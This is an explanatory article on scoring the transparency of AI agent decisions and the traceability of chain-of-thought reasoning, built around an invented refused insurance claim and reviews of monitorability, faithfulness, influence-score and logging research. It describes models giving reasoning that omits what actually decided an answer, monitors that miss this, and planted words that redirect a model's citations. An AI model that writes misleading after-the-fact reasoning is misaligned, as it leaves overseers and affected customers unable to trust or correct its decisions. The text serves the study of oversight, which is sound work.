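# Measuring the transparency of individual AI decisions and the traceability of stated reasoning

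## AI agents, their decisions and the reasoning they write down

The transparency of an AI decision is the degree to which a given person can see what the decision was based on. The idea applies to any automated system, but it has become most pressing for AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps and can use search engines, databases or program code. An agent can repair software, sort applications or settle an insurance claim, and it typically writes out reasons in ordinary sentences as it works. These sentences look like an explanation of the decision, and researchers have spent several years testing how far they actually explain it. The tests are hard to follow without knowing roughly how an agent produces the sentences.

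### How a language model writes

A language model is a neural network, essentially a very long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, that takes in a text and computes what is likely to come next. It works in tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks. Sebastian Raschka, who writes technical explainers on model design, describes how software cuts the input into tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of processing blocks, which most papers call layers. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model from the summer of 2026, has 22 layers. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the stack again for the next token, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 passes. The choice usually involves some chance, so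 the same input can lead to a different reply on a second run.

Within one pass, information moves only upwards through the model's layers. A result reached near the top can return to the bottom for further work only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it on the next pass. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any long enough series of dependent steps must therefore run through the written text, which serves as the model's working memory. This written working is usually called chain of thought. Stated reasoning means the same thing and covers both the working before an answer and any reasons given alongside it.

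People first got chains of thought by asking for them in the prompt. Reasoning models write extended working before they answer without being asked, because their developers trained them to do so through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to good final answers. According to Korbak and colleagues, reasoning from a model that was merely prompted for it is under the same pressure as any other output to look helpful and harmless. They argue that training that scores only the final answer puts no direct pressure on how the working looks, only on whether it helps the model reach a good answer. That is a reason to take a reasoning model's working more seriously, though the same researchers call these traces incomplete and warn that relevant reasoning can happen outside them.

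Raschka gives a toy example in which someone asks a model for two numbers with a sum of 10 and a product of 21. The model tries 5 and 5, finds that the product is 25, then tries 3 and 7 and checks both conditions. The scratch work is several times longer than the answer, which is a handful of tokens. On real tasks, the scratch work runs from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers.

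How much a model needs to write out its reasoning depends on the task and the model. A current system can probably compare two dates without writing anything down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), reports in *An Alien Mind* that models are becoming much smarter even without verbalised reasoning. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did. Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI says this was not intentional and objects to a press report that a new technique had made the model's thinking less transparent.

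The technique in that report is looping, which sends a token through the same layers more than once and so adds computation without adding text. Nanbeige, for example, runs its 22 layers twice, for an effective 44. Raschka thinks Astra probably uses some form of looping, though OpenAI had not confirmed this when he wrote. He doubts that looping explains the shorter reasoning, which leaves readers less text to examine. A more capable model may simply make fewer false starts.

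### What an agent adds

On its own, a language model only produces text. An agent is a language model running in a loop with a program that can use tools for it. The model can write a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues. In an example from Anthropic's *Thinking*, documentation for developers who use the Claude models, a user asks about the weather in Paris. The model reasons, calls a weather tool, gets back a temperature and "sunny", and answers. Longer tasks repeat this cycle many times. Current models can also reason between calls, so they can use one result to choose the next tool.

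Reasoning and tool calls alternate less strictly than they used to. According to OpenAI's notes on the model, GPT-6 can continue reasoning or call other tools while an earlier call is still open. Anyone who reads the log afterwards has to work out which results had arrived when the model wrote a given sentence. A smaller problem with Claude logs is that several recent models write progress updates between tool calls for the person watching. When summaries are switched on, these updates come back in the same format as the reasoning, and a reader cannot tell them apart.

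### The run record, and who can read it

A run record is the full log of one decision: inputs, model version, stated reasoning, tool calls, tool results and output. Much of this information is routinely recorded. The sample response in OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* includes an identifier, a time stamp and the exact model version. Google's *Gemini の思考*, a Japanese-language guide to reasoning in the Gemini models, describes a single list of user input, reasoning steps, tool calls and output in chronological order, which is close to what an auditor would ask for.

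Records of an AI agent's decisions usually lack the reasoning. OpenAI's sample response has an entry for reasoning, but the summary inside it is empty. Google's reasoning steps always include an encrypted representation of the model's internal reasoning state, while the readable summary is optional and may be blank. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna (2026) describes searching the session logs on his own disk for the reasoning of Anthropic's programming agent. He found a 600-character signature with no text, and concluded that he could log the agent's inputs, outputs and actions, but not the reasoning behind them. The amount of reasoning can be visible even when its content is not. A usage report in OpenAI's guide shows that 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens were used for reasoning that the customer never sees.

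Some models provide their raw reasoning, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* notes that the company's hosted models do not provide theirs. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, from December 2025, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a small DeepSeek R1 model and Kimi K2 Thinking as models from other developers that give full access to their reasoning.

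Closed models have since moved the other way, toward showing less of their reasoning. The Amazon Web Services page *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. As of November 2026, no display setting for Claude returns the raw text, and the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, hide even the summary unless the developer requests it. OpenAI also provides summaries only on request. Google's *Gemini が考えています* explains that Gemini returns only the final output by default.

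According to Pachocki, OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, mainly to protect the chain of thought from supervision pressure, and secondarily to stop competitors from training their own models on it. If the public can read a model's reasoning, the developer has a strong reason to train it to look respectable, which makes it less useful as evidence of what the model is doing. Korbak and colleagues also recognise this danger, but they don't recommend either showing or hiding the reasoning. Hiding it preserves its value as evidence for the developer but withholds it from everyone else, including the people whose claims and applications the agent decides.

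A summary only partly makes up for not seeing a model's full reasoning. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. If something is missing from the summary, an outsider cannot tell whether the reasoning left it out or the summariser did. Seeing no reasoning at all is worse. OpenAI found that monitoring only a model's actions and final outputs was far less effective than monitoring its full chain of thought.

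### A refused claim

An invented case makes the difficulty concrete. A traveller insures a holiday, falls ill, cancels and claims 2,400 euros. The insurer gives such claims to an agent that runs on an open-weight model on the insurer's own computers, so the raw reasoning goes into the run record. The agent receives the claim file and an instruction to pay or refuse, with reasons. Three tool calls fetch the policy, the medical certificate and the customer's claims history. The agent then writes four steps:

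1. Clause 4.2 of the policy covers cancellation through illness if a doctor certifies the illness promptly.
2. The date on the certificate is three days after the planned departure.
3. The claims history shows two earlier cancellation claims in three years.
4. Three days after departure is not prompt, so the claim does not meet clause 4.2. Refuse.

The customer gets a refusal. The policy does not define "promptly", and a human handler could reasonably have gone either way.

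The claim file also contains a note, "probably fraud", that an employee typed in before the agent started. None of the four steps mentions the note, but it was in the model's input on every pass that produced the steps and the refusal.

A reader can follow most of the path to this decision. Step 1 is based on a clause in the policy, step 2 on a date on the certificate, and step 3 on a database result. The conclusion in step 4 is based on the clause and the date. Step 3 doesn't contribute to it, since nothing after that step uses the earlier claims. A reviewer with the run record could check all of this in a few minutes and would find no false statement.

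The record cannot show whether that path produced the decision. Perhaps the late certificate was enough, and the agent would have refused with or without the note. Or perhaps the note turned an undecided case into a refusal, and the model then wrote four steps to fit it. The record could be identical in both situations. In a 2025 account of its own experiments, Anthropic compares this to a student who gets a slip of paper with the answer before an exam and hands in working that never mentions it. The working may be flawless, but if the slip decided the answer, the working lacks faithfulness, which means it does not correctly represent what produced the output.

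Suppose instead that the agent had written only "documents insufficient", and that this was the actual reason for its decision. The stated reason would be true, but nobody could trace it to a page. So evidence that a reason is true is not evidence that it is traceable, or vice versa. The customer, who may have a legal right to an explanation, has an interest in both.

### What it takes to show a cause

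Saying that the note caused the refusal is a counterfactual statement, because it depends on what the agent would have done with the same claim, on the same day, with no note in the file. Nobody can observe that directly, but the insurer can come close with an intervention, which is a deliberate change to one part of a run to see what else changes. The insurer would delete the two-word note, leave everything else alone and run the claim several times, because the model's output varies by chance. If the agent mostly pays without the note and mostly refuses with it, the note made a difference. Anthropic's experiments make the same comparison, between a model's answers with and without a planted hint. Correlation is not enough to show that the note caused the refusal. The insurer's archive might show that the agent refuses most claims with a fraud note and few of the others, but handlers tend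 to write such notes on claims with weak papers, and the weak papers alone could explain the refusals. Similarly, arguments for refusal nearly always accompany refusals, but this doesn't show that the arguments led to the decision, because they would appear even if the model had settled on refusing first and composed them afterwards.

Because the insurer runs the model itself, it can do more than delete a note. It can change the date in step 2, let the model continue from there and see whether it still refuses. Korbak and colleagues list such changes among the ways to measure whether a chain of thought matters to the output. A customer of a hosted model has fewer options. Anthropic's interface does not allow users to edit or rearrange the reasoning in the model's latest turn, and on the newest Claude models, changing an earlier message can make the interface reject a request that sends back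 the reasoning written after it. The customer can still remove the note and rerun the model from the start, but cannot rewrite a step partway through.

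## Scoring the transparency of one decision

Decision-level transparency depends on who is asking about the decision and what they want to know. In the case of the insurer's refusal, the customer may want to know what would have had to be different for the claim to succeed. A handler who reviews the refusal wants to know which documents support it, and an auditor wants to know whether the fraud note mattered. The handler can find an answer in the run record within minutes, but the auditor can't find one there. A transparency score expresses decision-level transparency as a number or grade, so the same refusal can deserve a high score for the handler and a low one for the auditor.

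People who build agents also want different things from transparency. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at a large technology company who had built multi-agent systems. One wanted users to learn what a tool cannot do. Another thought it too early to show ordinary users much, and wanted developers to see the inner workings to find bugs. A log detailed enough for debugging would be little help to a user who wants to know the tool's limits.

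### A standard for whole systems

Many transparency requirements concern a system as a whole. A developer can publish what data went into a model, how it performed in tests and where it tends to fail. That information is the same for every claim the insurer handles, so it cannot explain why the insurer refused one traveller's claim.

The standard IEEE 7001-2021 is an example of the system-level approach. It was published in March 2022, according to AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*. *IEEE P7001*, by Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), describes the draft, which they helped to write. The draft covers five groups with an interest in a system: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 to 5. Each level requires a particular property, and an assessor checks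 whether the system has it.

The draft's robot levels for accident investigators build on one another. Level 1 requires a device that records the robot's surroundings, and level 2 requires a time-stamped log of inputs, commands and movements. At level 3, the log must follow a recognised format and include high-level decisions. Level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions, and level 5 adds tools for visualising the log. The scale for users is different. Level 1 requires a manual, and level 3 requires a function that lets the user ask "why did you just do that?"

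The insurer's agent logs its inputs, its decision and its reasons, so with a recognised log format it would get a high rating, level 4, on the investigators' scale. It would get this rating whether or not the fraud note decided this particular claim. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of honest information relevant to the causes of a decision, but level 4 only requires the log to contain reasons. A robot that follows hand-written rules probably logs the rule it applied, but a language model's logged reasons may have little to do with what caused its decision.

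### Scores from reading the reasoning

A score for one decision has to come from that decision's own record. An easy way to get one is to give the text to a second language model, called a judge model, with a rubric for assigning high and low marks.

*Enhancing Clinical Decision-Making* (Chen, Albarqawi and Chen, 2025) describes AI agents that predicted whether intensive care patients would die and how long they would stay. A "transparency agent" then assessed the explanation for explainability (whether it identifies and justifies the important factors), interpretability (whether clinicians, patients and administrators can follow it) and traceability (whether it leads back to the input data). Over eight runs with about 150 patients each, a single-agent system averaged 86.21 out of 100 and a team of agents averaged 85.50.

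These scores are hard to interpret because the paper reports neither the three component scores nor their weights. A reader cannot tell where the gap of 0.71 points comes from or whether larger differences cancelled out. The single agent predicted deaths correctly 56% of the time and the team 59%, in a sample where about half the patients had died. A poor prediction can have a transparent explanation, so these results do not contradict a transparency score of 86, but they show that such a score is no sign that a prediction had good grounds.

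*Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes its whole rubric, which makes its score much easier to examine. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, marks a piece of reasoning from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality. The researchers convert each mark to a scale from 0 to 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4, then average the four results to get the reasoning score. To rate a whole model, they sample 16 attempts at each problem, keep the 10% of attempts in which the model was most confident, and average the scores of a sample of the attempts they kept. This method detects differences that accuracy does not. For example, two models that each solved 63.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems differed by 16.5 points out of 100.

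The rubric defines "faithfulness" as reasoning that is internally consistent and stays on the problem "without hidden shortcuts or leaps", but the auditor needs to know whether the stated reasoning reflects what produced the refusal. A judge that reads only the text cannot check that. The four steps of the insurance refusal contain no contradiction. A judge might give them 5 for faithfulness, coherence and factuality, and 4 for utility because step 3 doesn't contribute to the conclusion. The reasoning score would be (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 1) / 4, or about 0.94, even if the fraud note had determined the outcome.

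The rubric can also give low scores to reasoning that may well be faithful. In one example from Pathak and colleagues, a model has to find the greatest common factor of 6432 and 132 and add 11. It first gets a factor of 4, questions the result, tries another method, gets 12, writes that it is confused, checks again and correctly answers 23. The judge gave this 2 on all four criteria. That is a fair mark for the writing, but the reasoning may be better evidence of how the model reached 23 than a tidy proof would be, because the answer changed when the working changed.

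Agreement with human readers does not show that a judge can tell what produced an answer, because the readers see only the same text. Ten annotators marked 500 samples, and the judge's score was within one point of theirs 78% of the time, on a scale of only five points. Judges also miss gaps in the text itself. *C2-Faith* (2026) reports that when researchers deleted steps from verified reasoning, judge models systematically overestimated how complete the remainder was.

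### Scores for evidence support

An evidence-support score measures how well documents support the parts of a decision. *ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses one in a test of 500 tasks. In each task, an agent makes a research decision, such as which problem a team should tackle next, using only papers from before a cutoff date. Each type of task has three decision slots, which are the parts of an answer that need support. In a planning task, the slots are the top priority, the order or dependencies of the options, and the grounds for ranking them.

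Scoring happens after the agent has answered. A language model extracts the text for each slot, and a search program finds the three most similar passages in the evidence supplied with the answer. A judge model then assesses how directly the passages support the slot, whether the answer explains the link from evidence to conclusion, and whether any conflict remains unresolved. It gives each slot a score from 0 to 1, and the traceability score is the average of these scores. Similarity is used only to find the passages and does not raise the score, nor does having many passages.

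For the refused claim, suitable slots would be the clause that applies, the fact that breaches it and the judgement that three days is not prompt. The policy and the certificate directly support the first two, which might score 1.0 each. The judgement might score 0.4, because it depends on the undefined term "promptly". The average is 0.8, but the 0.4 is more useful to the customer because it shows which point to appeal.

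Because the scorer looks for the passages afterwards, a high score shows only that support exists, not that the agent used it. A well-supported decision can also be a poor one. Tian and colleagues describe a planning answer that scored 0.892 for traceability but only 0.200 for agreement with later developments in the field. The agent had found relevant evidence about a gap in evaluation methods but ranked that gap last because the tools were immature. The reference answer ranked it first.

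Different methods of checking support can also disagree badly. *AgentLTL* (2026) compares a computed check of whether an answer is grounded in tool results with the verdict of a judge model that read the full tool trace. The two agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 runs. Chance alone would produce agreement on about 75%, because the computed check accepted only 20.9% of answers and the judge 6.4%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.09.

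### Influence scores from the run record

In *Visible Reasoning*, Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues at Amazon Web Services (2026) want to keep language models out of the scoring entirely. They compare their approach to a financial audit, in which the auditor examines receipts instead of asking the company whether its transactions were legitimate. Their Filtered Decision Log appears beside an agent's answer, with a short rationale and a list of the tool results that went into the answer, sorted by an influence score. A score of 0.70 or more is labelled High, 0.40 to 0.70 is Medium, and anything lower is Low. The user can exclude a source and run the agent again.

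The score relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the content of a text, and texts on similar subjects get lists that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how close the directions are, with 1 for identical directions and values near 0 for unrelated texts. The method also uses the tree structure of the run record, in which each event hangs below the stage that led to it. A source's reasoning ancestors are the stages above it in which the model wrote text. Four signals go into the score:

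- FA, final answer similarity, is the cosine similarity between the source and the final answer.
- AVG, average relevancy, is the source's mean similarity to its reasoning ancestors.
- PERSIST, persistence, is the share of those ancestors with a similarity above 0.30.
- DEPTH, structural proximity, is 1 / (1 + n), where n is the number of reasoning ancestors.

The influence score is S = 0.40 FA + 0.30 AVG + 0.20 PERSIST + 0.10 DEPTH. Anbalagan and colleagues say they chose the weights by intuition.

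Suppose the insurer's log places each tool result below all four written steps, so n is 4 and DEPTH is 0.20. If the certificate's similarities to the steps are 0.60, 0.90, 0.25 and 0.65, then AVG is 0.60, and PERSIST is 0.75 because three of the four values exceed 0.30. With an FA of 0.75, the certificate scores 0.30 + 0.18 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.65. The table gives invented values for all three sources.

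| Source | FA | AVG | PERSIST | DEPTH | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical certificate | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.65 | Medium |
| Policy | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.60 | Medium |
| Claims history | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.35 | Low |

This looks like a sensible account of the refusal. The certificate and the policy carry the argument, and the earlier claims come last.

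Some sources have no reasoning ancestors, so their AVG and PERSIST are zero and the original weights would limit their score to 0.50. The method then moves the combined 0.50 weight of AVG and PERSIST to FA and DEPTH in their existing ratio of 4 to 1, which raises those weights to 0.80 and 0.20. Anbalagan and colleagues illustrate this with a career adviser agent and a fictional student. The student's social media profile had an FA of 0.68 and a DEPTH of 1.00, so it scored 0.80 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 1.00 = 0.74, or High. The original weights would have given it 0.37, or Low.

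The insurance agent wrote nothing before it called its tools, so the results could easily appear directly below the claim in its log, with no reasoning above them. The certificate would then score 0.80, the policy 0.76 and the claims history 0.52. Every source would move up one label, although the documents and the refusal would be unchanged. The method adjusts the weights separately for each source, so one list can mix the two sets of weights. The user interface indicates when the method has adjusted them.

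### High scores for sources that did not matter

Anbalagan and colleagues state that their scores "are not causal attribution". A score of 0.70 means that a source's content closely matches the answer and the reasoning, not that the source contributed 70% of the decision.

The insurance case shows that a document's score can differ widely from its effect on the decision, which could lead an auditor to the wrong document. Suppose the insurer replaces the late certificate with one dated on the day of departure, leaves the fraud note in the file and runs the claim several times, and the agent still refuses. The insurer then restores the late certificate and deletes the note, and the agent pays. The refusal therefore depended on the note and not on the certificate's date. Yet in the original run the certificate has the highest score, because the agent wrote about it. The note has no score, because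 the method only ranks tool results and the note arrived with the claim file.

Experimental evidence suggests that word overlap between an answer and a passage is a poor guide to whether the model used that passage. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave a small language model five passages per question and asked it to cite one for each sentence of its answer. They then copied four words from the answer into a passage the model had not cited and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the article was still available.

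On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the altered passage for 145 of 1,123 claims, or 13%. On a set based on other web pages, it moved for 25 of 864, or 3%. Without the planted words, the model cited none of those passages for those claims, so the words caused the change. Khan and Bhuyan tested citations that a model wrote, not embedding scores, but the same trick would probably work on embedding scores too, because pasting sentences from the refusal into any document would make the two more similar.

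### What the trials of influence scores found

Anbalagan and colleagues tested whether their ranking of tools is related to the tools' causal effect on the agent's answer. In each of three invented scenarios, they removed the top-ranked tool, reran the agent and measured how similar the new answer was to the old one. They then did the same with the bottom-ranked tool.

| Scenario | Similarity without the top source | Similarity without the bottom source |
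|---|---|---|
| Career advice | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Investment | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Travel | 0.75 | 0.89 |

The top source mattered more all three times, which is encouraging but weak evidence, because a ranking unrelated to influence would get the same result one time in eight. The procedure does not include a second run with every tool in place, so it is unclear how much of each change is ordinary variation between runs. The test also measures change with embeddings, as the scores do. An answer that loses a much-quoted source will read differently even if the recommendation stays the same.

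The order of the scores is more informative than their sizes. In the investment scenario, the top and bottom sources scored 0.70 and 0.66, and the two removals differed by 0.15 in similarity. In the career scenario, the scores were much further apart, at 0.74 and 0.37, yet the removals differed by only 0.19.

The career scenario also produced a result that does not depend on text similarity or the score. When the button for excluding a source was used to remove the social media profile, the agent changed its decision and recommended becoming a data scientist instead of a policy analyst. This kind of test still needs care, because removing a source can affect the decision in other ways. If the insurer removed the medical certificate, the agent would have a good new reason to refuse, so replacing the certificate is a better test than deleting it.

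For the user evaluation, Anbalagan and colleagues recruited 25 professionals with experience of building chatbots and 25 students in computer science or related fields. After guided sessions with all three scenarios, each participant gave a thumbs up or down on whether the ranked evidence helped them "understand and trust" the recommendation. All 25 professionals and 21 of the students approved (92% overall). No participant used a version without the ranking for comparison, and the single question combined understanding with trust. Participants might have approved of a wrong ranking just as often. The study is decent evidence that technically trained people like the display, but little evidence about whether it would help an insurance customer understand a refusal.

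*AgentSHAP* (2025) scores an agent's tools by rerunning the agent with different subsets of them. It calculates each tool's Shapley value, the average change that adding the tool makes across all the orders in which the tools could be added. The number of subsets grows from eight with three tools to 1,024 with ten, so the method uses a random sample. For the insurer, this would be slower and more expensive than comparing embeddings, and the method would have to treat the fraud note as an extra tool to score it. But the scores would be based on what the agent did when sources were missing.

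### One number or several

Averaging several measures into one transparency score can hide what is wrong with a decision. Suppose the insurer scores each decision from 0 to 1 on readability, evidence support and whether reruns confirm the stated reasons, then averages the three. The four-step refusal gets 1.0 for readability and 0.8 for support, but 0 for the reruns because they show that the note determined the outcome. Its average is 0.60. Another refusal, which gives only the true reason "documents insufficient", might get 0.7, 0.1 and 1.0, which also averages 0.60. The insurer should decide the first claim again without the note, while the second customer needs to know which document was missing.

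Any weighted sum lets a good mark in one component make up for a bad one in another, and the weights determine how much. Equal weights don't avoid this problem. In the rubric of Pathak and colleagues, the marks for faithfulness, coherence and utility have correlations of 0.90 to 0.98, while factuality is much more independent. An average of the four therefore gives about three quarters of the weight to nearly a single quality, the smoothness of the logic, so a hallucinated fact in a well-ordered argument lowers the score relatively little.

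A single number has some advantages. An insurer with 10,000 refusals a month has to choose which ones a person will look at, and it cannot sort them by a written assessment. A profile of separate scores is harder to read, and it lets a company advertise whichever score looks best. The four students who disliked the influence ranking had trouble with interpreting AVG and PERSIST, not with the idea of a ranking. Combining components also loses little information when they mostly measure the same thing. Pathak and colleagues, for example, could drop any one of the three related criteria without changing their main results much.

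These arguments are mostly about comparing many decisions. For someone examining one refusal, a profile is better, because each score measures something different and calls for a different response. Winfield and colleagues take a similar view of whole systems. They warn that simply calling a system compliant with the standard would be misleading, and they report a level for each group instead. Tian and colleagues likewise keep traceability separate from factual accuracy, agreement with later developments and persuasiveness. Their planning answer scored 0.892 for traceability and 0.200 for agreement with later developments, a difference that an average of 0.546 would have hidden.

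A profile can also leave a score blank. Tian and colleagues give no traceability score to models that answered without any supplied evidence, because there was nothing to trace. Similarly, if the insurer has never rerun the claim without the fraud note, the note's influence should be recorded as "not tested". An average has to count the untested item as zero or leave it out, and leaving it out would raise the refusal's score from 0.60 to 0.90.

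## What makes a chain of reasoning traceable

A chain of reasoning is traceable if a reader can follow each step back to recorded evidence and forward to the decision. Traceability comes in degrees, which can be described as five levels, each adding a requirement to those below it.

1. The record contains the steps. The insurer's run record has all four steps word for word, which few hosted models would allow.
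2. Each step points to its evidence. Step 2 mentions the certificate, which is enough for a reader who has only one certificate to look at. A firmer link would give the file's identifier, the page and a hash, which is a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file.
3. The links from the steps to the decision are explicit. Step 4 uses the clause and the date, and the refusal follows from step 4. Readers currently have to work this out from the wording. An explicit record would list these links and show that step 3, about the earlier claims, leads nowhere.
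4. A third party can reconstruct the decision from the record alone, including what else the agent could have done and why it chose as it did. An ombudsman could mostly do this for the refusal, but would get stuck at "promptly", because neither the policy nor the agent explains why three days is too long.
5. Someone can replay the run. The insurer needs the model's weights and settings, the claim file as it stood that day and the results of the three tool calls.

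Suppose the insurer meets all five requirements. It adds the identifiers and links, gets the agent to state its standard for promptness, and replays the run with the same random choices. The replay produces the same steps and the same refusal. The fraud note may still have decided the claim, because it was in the input both times. An unchanged replay repeats whatever caused the first result, so every link in the record can be accurate even if the chain omits the actual cause.

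Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, give a reason to expect such cases: a language model can write a plausible chain because its words and steps are strongly associated in the training data, even if the chain didn't cause the answer. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, call reasoning traces "necessary but insufficient" because the model is reporting on itself. They recommend matching each stated intention to the tool call and result that followed, which shows whether what an agent wrote differs from what it did. The insurance agent's account matches its actions, because it wrote about the documents it had fetched.

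Traceability is still useful because it lets a reviewer catch a misread date and lets the insurer repeat a run with the note removed. Logs also help locate failures. Chaduvula and colleagues had a language model check agents' logs for a list of faults without seeing which runs had succeeded. Inconsistent tracking of the task's current state was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones.

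### Formats for recording a decision

How traceable a decision can be depends on what the software records. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a format called the Decision Event Schema for recording automated decisions that use rules, trained models or both. It has six groups of fields, which Solozobov calls properties.

| Property | Contents | In the refused claim |
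|---|---|---|
| Decision context | Trigger, inputs with sources and versions, configuration | Claim file, policy, certificate, claims history |
| Decision logic | Rules or model used, confidence, output | Model version, "refuse" |
| Decision boundary | Other decisions that fed in, systems that use the result | The employee's fraud assessment, the payment system |
| Quality indicators | Confidence, completeness and age of the data, risk level | All three documents present |
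| Human override | Whether a person changed the result, who and why | No override |
| Temporal metadata | Time, sequence number, hash chain | Time of the refusal and its place in the log |

Ten fields are required, including the output, the time and the hash chain. In a hash chain, every record contains the hash of the record before it, so changing an old record breaks the chain. Anything the insurer learns afterwards goes into a new, linked record.

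Detailed logging can slow down systems that make thousands of decisions a second, so the schema has three evidence tiers. A lightweight record contains little beyond the compulsory fields and is roughly 200 to 500 bytes. A sampled record adds the context and an abbreviated account of the logic, at 2 to 5 kilobytes. A full record covers all six properties, at 5 to 20 kilobytes. These sizes are Solozobov's estimates. Each record includes its tier, so an auditor can tell a deliberately short record from a damaged one.

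A lightweight record of the refusal would show that a model refused a claim at a certain time, but it would not name any documents. The insurer has little reason to choose lightweight records to save storage, since full records of 10,000 refusals a month would need at most about 200 megabytes. A full record would list the claim file that contains the fraud note. However, the schema recommends storing personal data as hashes, so an auditor would need the original file to find the note. Even the full record has no field for the agent's four steps. For trained models, the schema covers inputs and outputs.

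Chang and Chang instead start from the reasoning, with a schema called TRACE that gives each claim a typed record. The type identifies the kind of reasoning the claim needs and therefore the test it must pass. The record contains the evidence, the warrant (the principle that connects the evidence to the conclusion), the tests and their failures, anything missing, and a verdict. Step 2 of the refusal is a factual claim that anyone can check against the certificate. Step 4 is an interpretation and needs a warrant for treating three days as too long. A TRACE record could list the definition of "promptly" as missing and defer the refusal until a person supplies one.

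The schema comes with a rule that an agent may not make a lasting change without a record and a verdict. Chang and Chang illustrate the rule with an invented flood rescue. A model confidently predicts that a plan will succeed, but its own scores show weak support for the prediction. The system holds the plan, asks for a drone observation, adds a revised claim to the record and clears a different route.

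The two researchers also state that TRACE is not a general measure of reasoning quality. Its scores show how well a record complies with a declared set of rules. A high score for the refusal would mean that the record had the required fields and passed the required tests. The schema could reveal the weak argument about promptness, but it would not reveal the fraud note unless something had already identified the note as a reason.

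The Minimal Explanation Packet gathers the evidence for one agent decision into a single file. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, a survey led by the Vector Institute in Toronto, propose six components:

- a summary of the plan, with key decision points and rejected alternatives
- references to the evidence, with hashes
- the inputs, outputs and errors of tool calls
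- any safety rules that the run triggered and any disparities between groups of people
- signatures and time stamps
- estimates of energy use, carbon emissions and computing steps, where available.

An automatic gate checks the packet before releasing the decision. The packet must have a signature, and its hashes must match the logs. The agent's actions must agree with its plan to a set degree, and the disparity between groups must stay below a limit. If a check fails, the system flags the decision, alerts a person and rolls the decision back. In the survey's example, an agent answers a question about an image, and the packet shows that the agent rejected a web search.

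The refusal would probably pass the first three checks. The fairness check is harder to apply because a disparity between groups only appears across many decisions, so the insurer would need a figure from its other claims. None of the checks tests what the agent would have done without the note. Chaduvula and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the survey, add verification signals to the packet, such as whether a replay with the same random seed and tools gives a consistent result. A replay that still included the note would not reveal its influence either.

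### Counting traceable decisions

*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) measures traceability in percentages. Its framework for robots is called TRACE but is unrelated to Chang and Chang's schema of the same name. Evidence traceability is the share of factors in a decision that have a documented chain back to a sensor reading. If three factors influenced a robot's decision to stop and the log connects two of them to a sensor reading, the score is 2/3.

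Decision reconstructability is all or nothing:

DR = (action logged) × (alternatives logged) × (rationale logged)

Each term is 1 or 0, so one missing item makes the result 0. The overall rate is the share of decisions with a DR of 1.

Temel simulated a warehouse robot in five situations, such as a forklift on a collision course, for 100 decision cycles each. In one cycle, a worker was 1.5 metres away and the robot stopped. The log recorded the distance and a collision risk of 0.70. It also recorded that the robot would have slowed down if the worker had been at least 2 metres away, and continued if the risk had been below 0.2. Temel deliberately included logging faults in the simulation, such as a rationale cut short in 2% of cycles and an incomplete list of alternative conditions in 2.5%.

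The paper reports 98.6% evidence traceability and 98.1% reconstructability, but the second figure conflicts with the paper's own count. If 23 of the 500 cycles were not fully reconstructable, then 477 were, or 95.4%. This lower figure is also consistent with the deliberate faults, which should prevent full reconstruction of about 1 − 0.98 × 0.975 = 4.5% of cycles, or 22 of them.

The 98.1% is the average of the rates for the five situations (96.6%, 98.2%, 99.0%, 98.0% and 98.8%). An all-or-nothing measure over 100 cycles can only produce whole percentages, so some incomplete records probably received partial credit. The count for evidence traceability also looks wrong, because Temel attributes the missing 1.4% to seven incomplete cycles, which would be correct only if all seven had lost every link. A third measure, the completeness of the log over time, is 99.0% in the text but averages 99.8%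 across the five situations. Temel did not run the rival explanation methods, so the paper's scores for them are estimates.

Even correct rates would be harder to interpret for a language model than for the simulated robot. The robot seems to choose by explicit thresholds, so its logged reason is probably the rule that selected the action. For the insurance agent, nobody knows in advance which factors belong in the calculation. The four steps use the clause, the certificate's date and the earlier claims, each of which can be traced to a document, so evidence traceability is 3/3, or 100%. If the fraud note was also a factor, the record has no chain for it and the score is 3/4, or 75%, but a reader cannot tell from the record which figure is right.

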